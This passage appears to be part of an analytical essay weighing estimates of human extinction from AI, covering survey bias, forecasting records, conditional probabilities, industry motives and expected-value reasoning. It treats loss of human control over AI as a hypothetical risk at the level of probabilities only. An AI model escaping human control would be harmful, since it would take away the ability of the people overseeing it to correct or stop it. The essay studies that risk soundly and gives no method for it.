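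People also easily forget that the probabilities are conditional. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI becomes extremely capable. If it does, the chance of losing control is 50 percent, and a loss of control has a 40 percent chance of causing extinction. If it doesn't, the chance of losing control is 10 percent and extinction is impossible. Averaged over both cases, the figures for steps 3 and 4 are 30 percent and 20 percent, which multiply to 6 percent. But the true chance of losing control and then going extinct is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 percent. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because people are most likely to lose control in the case where losing it is most dangerous.

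Splitting an argument into more steps can also lower the estimate. People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 1, so ten steps at 90 percent each come out at only 35 percent, even if nobody has a serious objection to any of them. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His warning is fair, but it doesn't justify leaving out a step that might really fail, such as step 4.

### Are the numbers more than guesses?

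Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. An insurer can count past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from orbits and the laws of motion. Estimates of extinction from AI, they argued, rest only on personal judgement. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who thinks 10 percent within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", also says "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

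One reply is to check how accurately the same people have predicted other things. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced the first accuracy results from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across all the questions that had been settled, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had little to do with how worried they were about the long run.

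The forecasting record doesn't show whether 3 percent or 0.38 percent is the better estimate. The superforecasters' mistake is a reason to doubt their low figure, because they expected slower progress in AI, which would mean less danger this century. But forecasters can misjudge how AI will do in a mathematics contest and still be right about how hard it is to kill eight billion people. Humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly help show which estimate was better, because both groups thought survival by far the most likely outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that even experts on AI necessarily have no record of predicting AGI.

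How a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates. In one experiment, researchers gave members of the public examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The median fell from 5 percent to about 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents meant such small numbers. Someone who meant one in a million would probably have entered 0 or 1 percent rather than 5, and researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers. Those are good reasons not to replace 5 percent with 1 in 15 million, but the experiment still makes it hard to put much weight on any exact figure.

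Agreement on a figure doesn't necessarily confirm it. Hinton endorsed 10 percent within a decade in the same week that Hubinger's estimate was in the news. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models the AI Impacts question, but models learn from text that includes earlier estimates, so their answers are hardly independent.

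AI Impacts defends the survey on narrower grounds. It argues that the survey disproves the old claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and that a government that decides to hurry or to regulate relies on some guess about the future anyway. This defense seems right. The surveys are good evidence that many researchers aren't confident that AI is safe, but poor evidence that the risk is 5 percent rather than 0.5 percent.

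### Who answers, and who doesn't

People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before it began, about three times that of the researchers in the 2023 survey. The question was slightly different, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to come.

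AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting mainly people who were already worried about AI. Its 2023 survey invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and about 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about that subject little or very little, the median estimate of the risk was still 5 percent, so respondents with a special interest in it can't explain the result by themselves.

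That doesn't settle what the majority who didn't respond think. In the 2024 survey, about 760 people gave a probability of at least 10 percent, about 4 percent of those AI Impacts invited. The other invited researchers may hold similar views, but the survey can't show that. The bias could also run the other way, since people with high hopes for AI may be keener to answer, and the 2024 sample probably had too few researchers from the leading companies, who publish less than they used to.

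Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that some questions told respondents to assume machines could outperform people at every task. The main extinction question made no such assumption, but it came at the end, after questions that might have influenced respondents.

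Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that let more than 4,000 AI researchers name their own worries. Only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. The survey's response rate was just 4 percent, so low response is a bigger problem here than in the AI Impacts surveys. The result doesn't contradict those surveys, because somebody can think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about false information, which is already here.

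### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the extinction scenarios "sci-fi". He says they appeal to the leading AI companies because they help with recruiting, according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Others suspect the warnings are just advertising.

Coxon answered this suspicion in advance, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). His resignation makes a stunt less likely, but there is better evidence than anyone's word. Rendall and colleagues note that many leading experts who signed the 2023 statement are independent of the industry. In 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded and six years before ChatGPT was released, AI Impacts found a median estimate of 5 percent for extremely bad outcomes, such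 as human extinction.

But sincere people can still be a biased sample. A company that tells recruits it is building superintelligence will attract people who believe it is coming, so agreement among its staff is weak evidence that they are right. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the non-profit Palisade Research's interviews with current and former employees of AI companies, including Irving and Nanda. Palisade admits that it found them through its own contacts and that too many came from safety teams. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her.

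Independent experts also expect slower change than company leaders do. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. It is therefore reasonable to give less weight to estimates from inside the companies. That still leaves some risk, since the outside estimates are above zero.

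### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Another complaint is that headlines about extinction draw attention away from immediate harms such as discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

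Researchers also seem able to worry about both false information and badly set AI goals. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 percent thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, while 46 percent thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

These results answer the claim about individuals fairly well, but they are weaker evidence about institutions, because parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. A legislator could read about extinction, remain just as worried about deepfakes, and still spend the year on a different bill. How much this happens probably depends on the measure. Outside audits and prompt incident reporting would help against fraud and hacking as well as loss of control, so they involve little conflict. A rule that only limits the speed of the most advanced research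 would do much less for someone whom an automated system unfairly refused a loan.

### Small chances of enormous losses

If a loss is big enough, even a tiny probability of it can outweigh everything else in a calculation. A stranger could demand money by claiming that the world will otherwise end, and if the claimed loss were large enough, the calculation would favor paying any finite sum. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Critics think the argument about AI works the same way, especially when it counts all the people who might live in the future.

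The best reply to the critics is that the estimates aren't tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is more than 1,000 times the limit Compton supposedly set for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. In a population of eight billion, it means about 30 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. If the probability were 1 in 15 million, the expected number would be about 530, and the critics would have a strong case.

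Whether a policy is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk and what is lost by adopting it. Suppose that slowing AI by a year would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, but would also delay medical advances that could have prevented 5 percent of the world's roughly 60 million deaths that year. The delay would then lead to three million deaths that could have been prevented. If the risk of extinction is 0.38 percent, the delay would also save about three million lives in expectation, so the gains and losses would be about equal. If the risk is 3 percent, as the AI specialists estimated, the delay would save 24 million lives in expectation, and if the risk is 1 in 15 million, it would save about 50.

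The answer depends just as much on the assumption that a year's delay cuts the risk by a tenth. None of these surveys asked how much a slowdown would reduce the risk of extinction.
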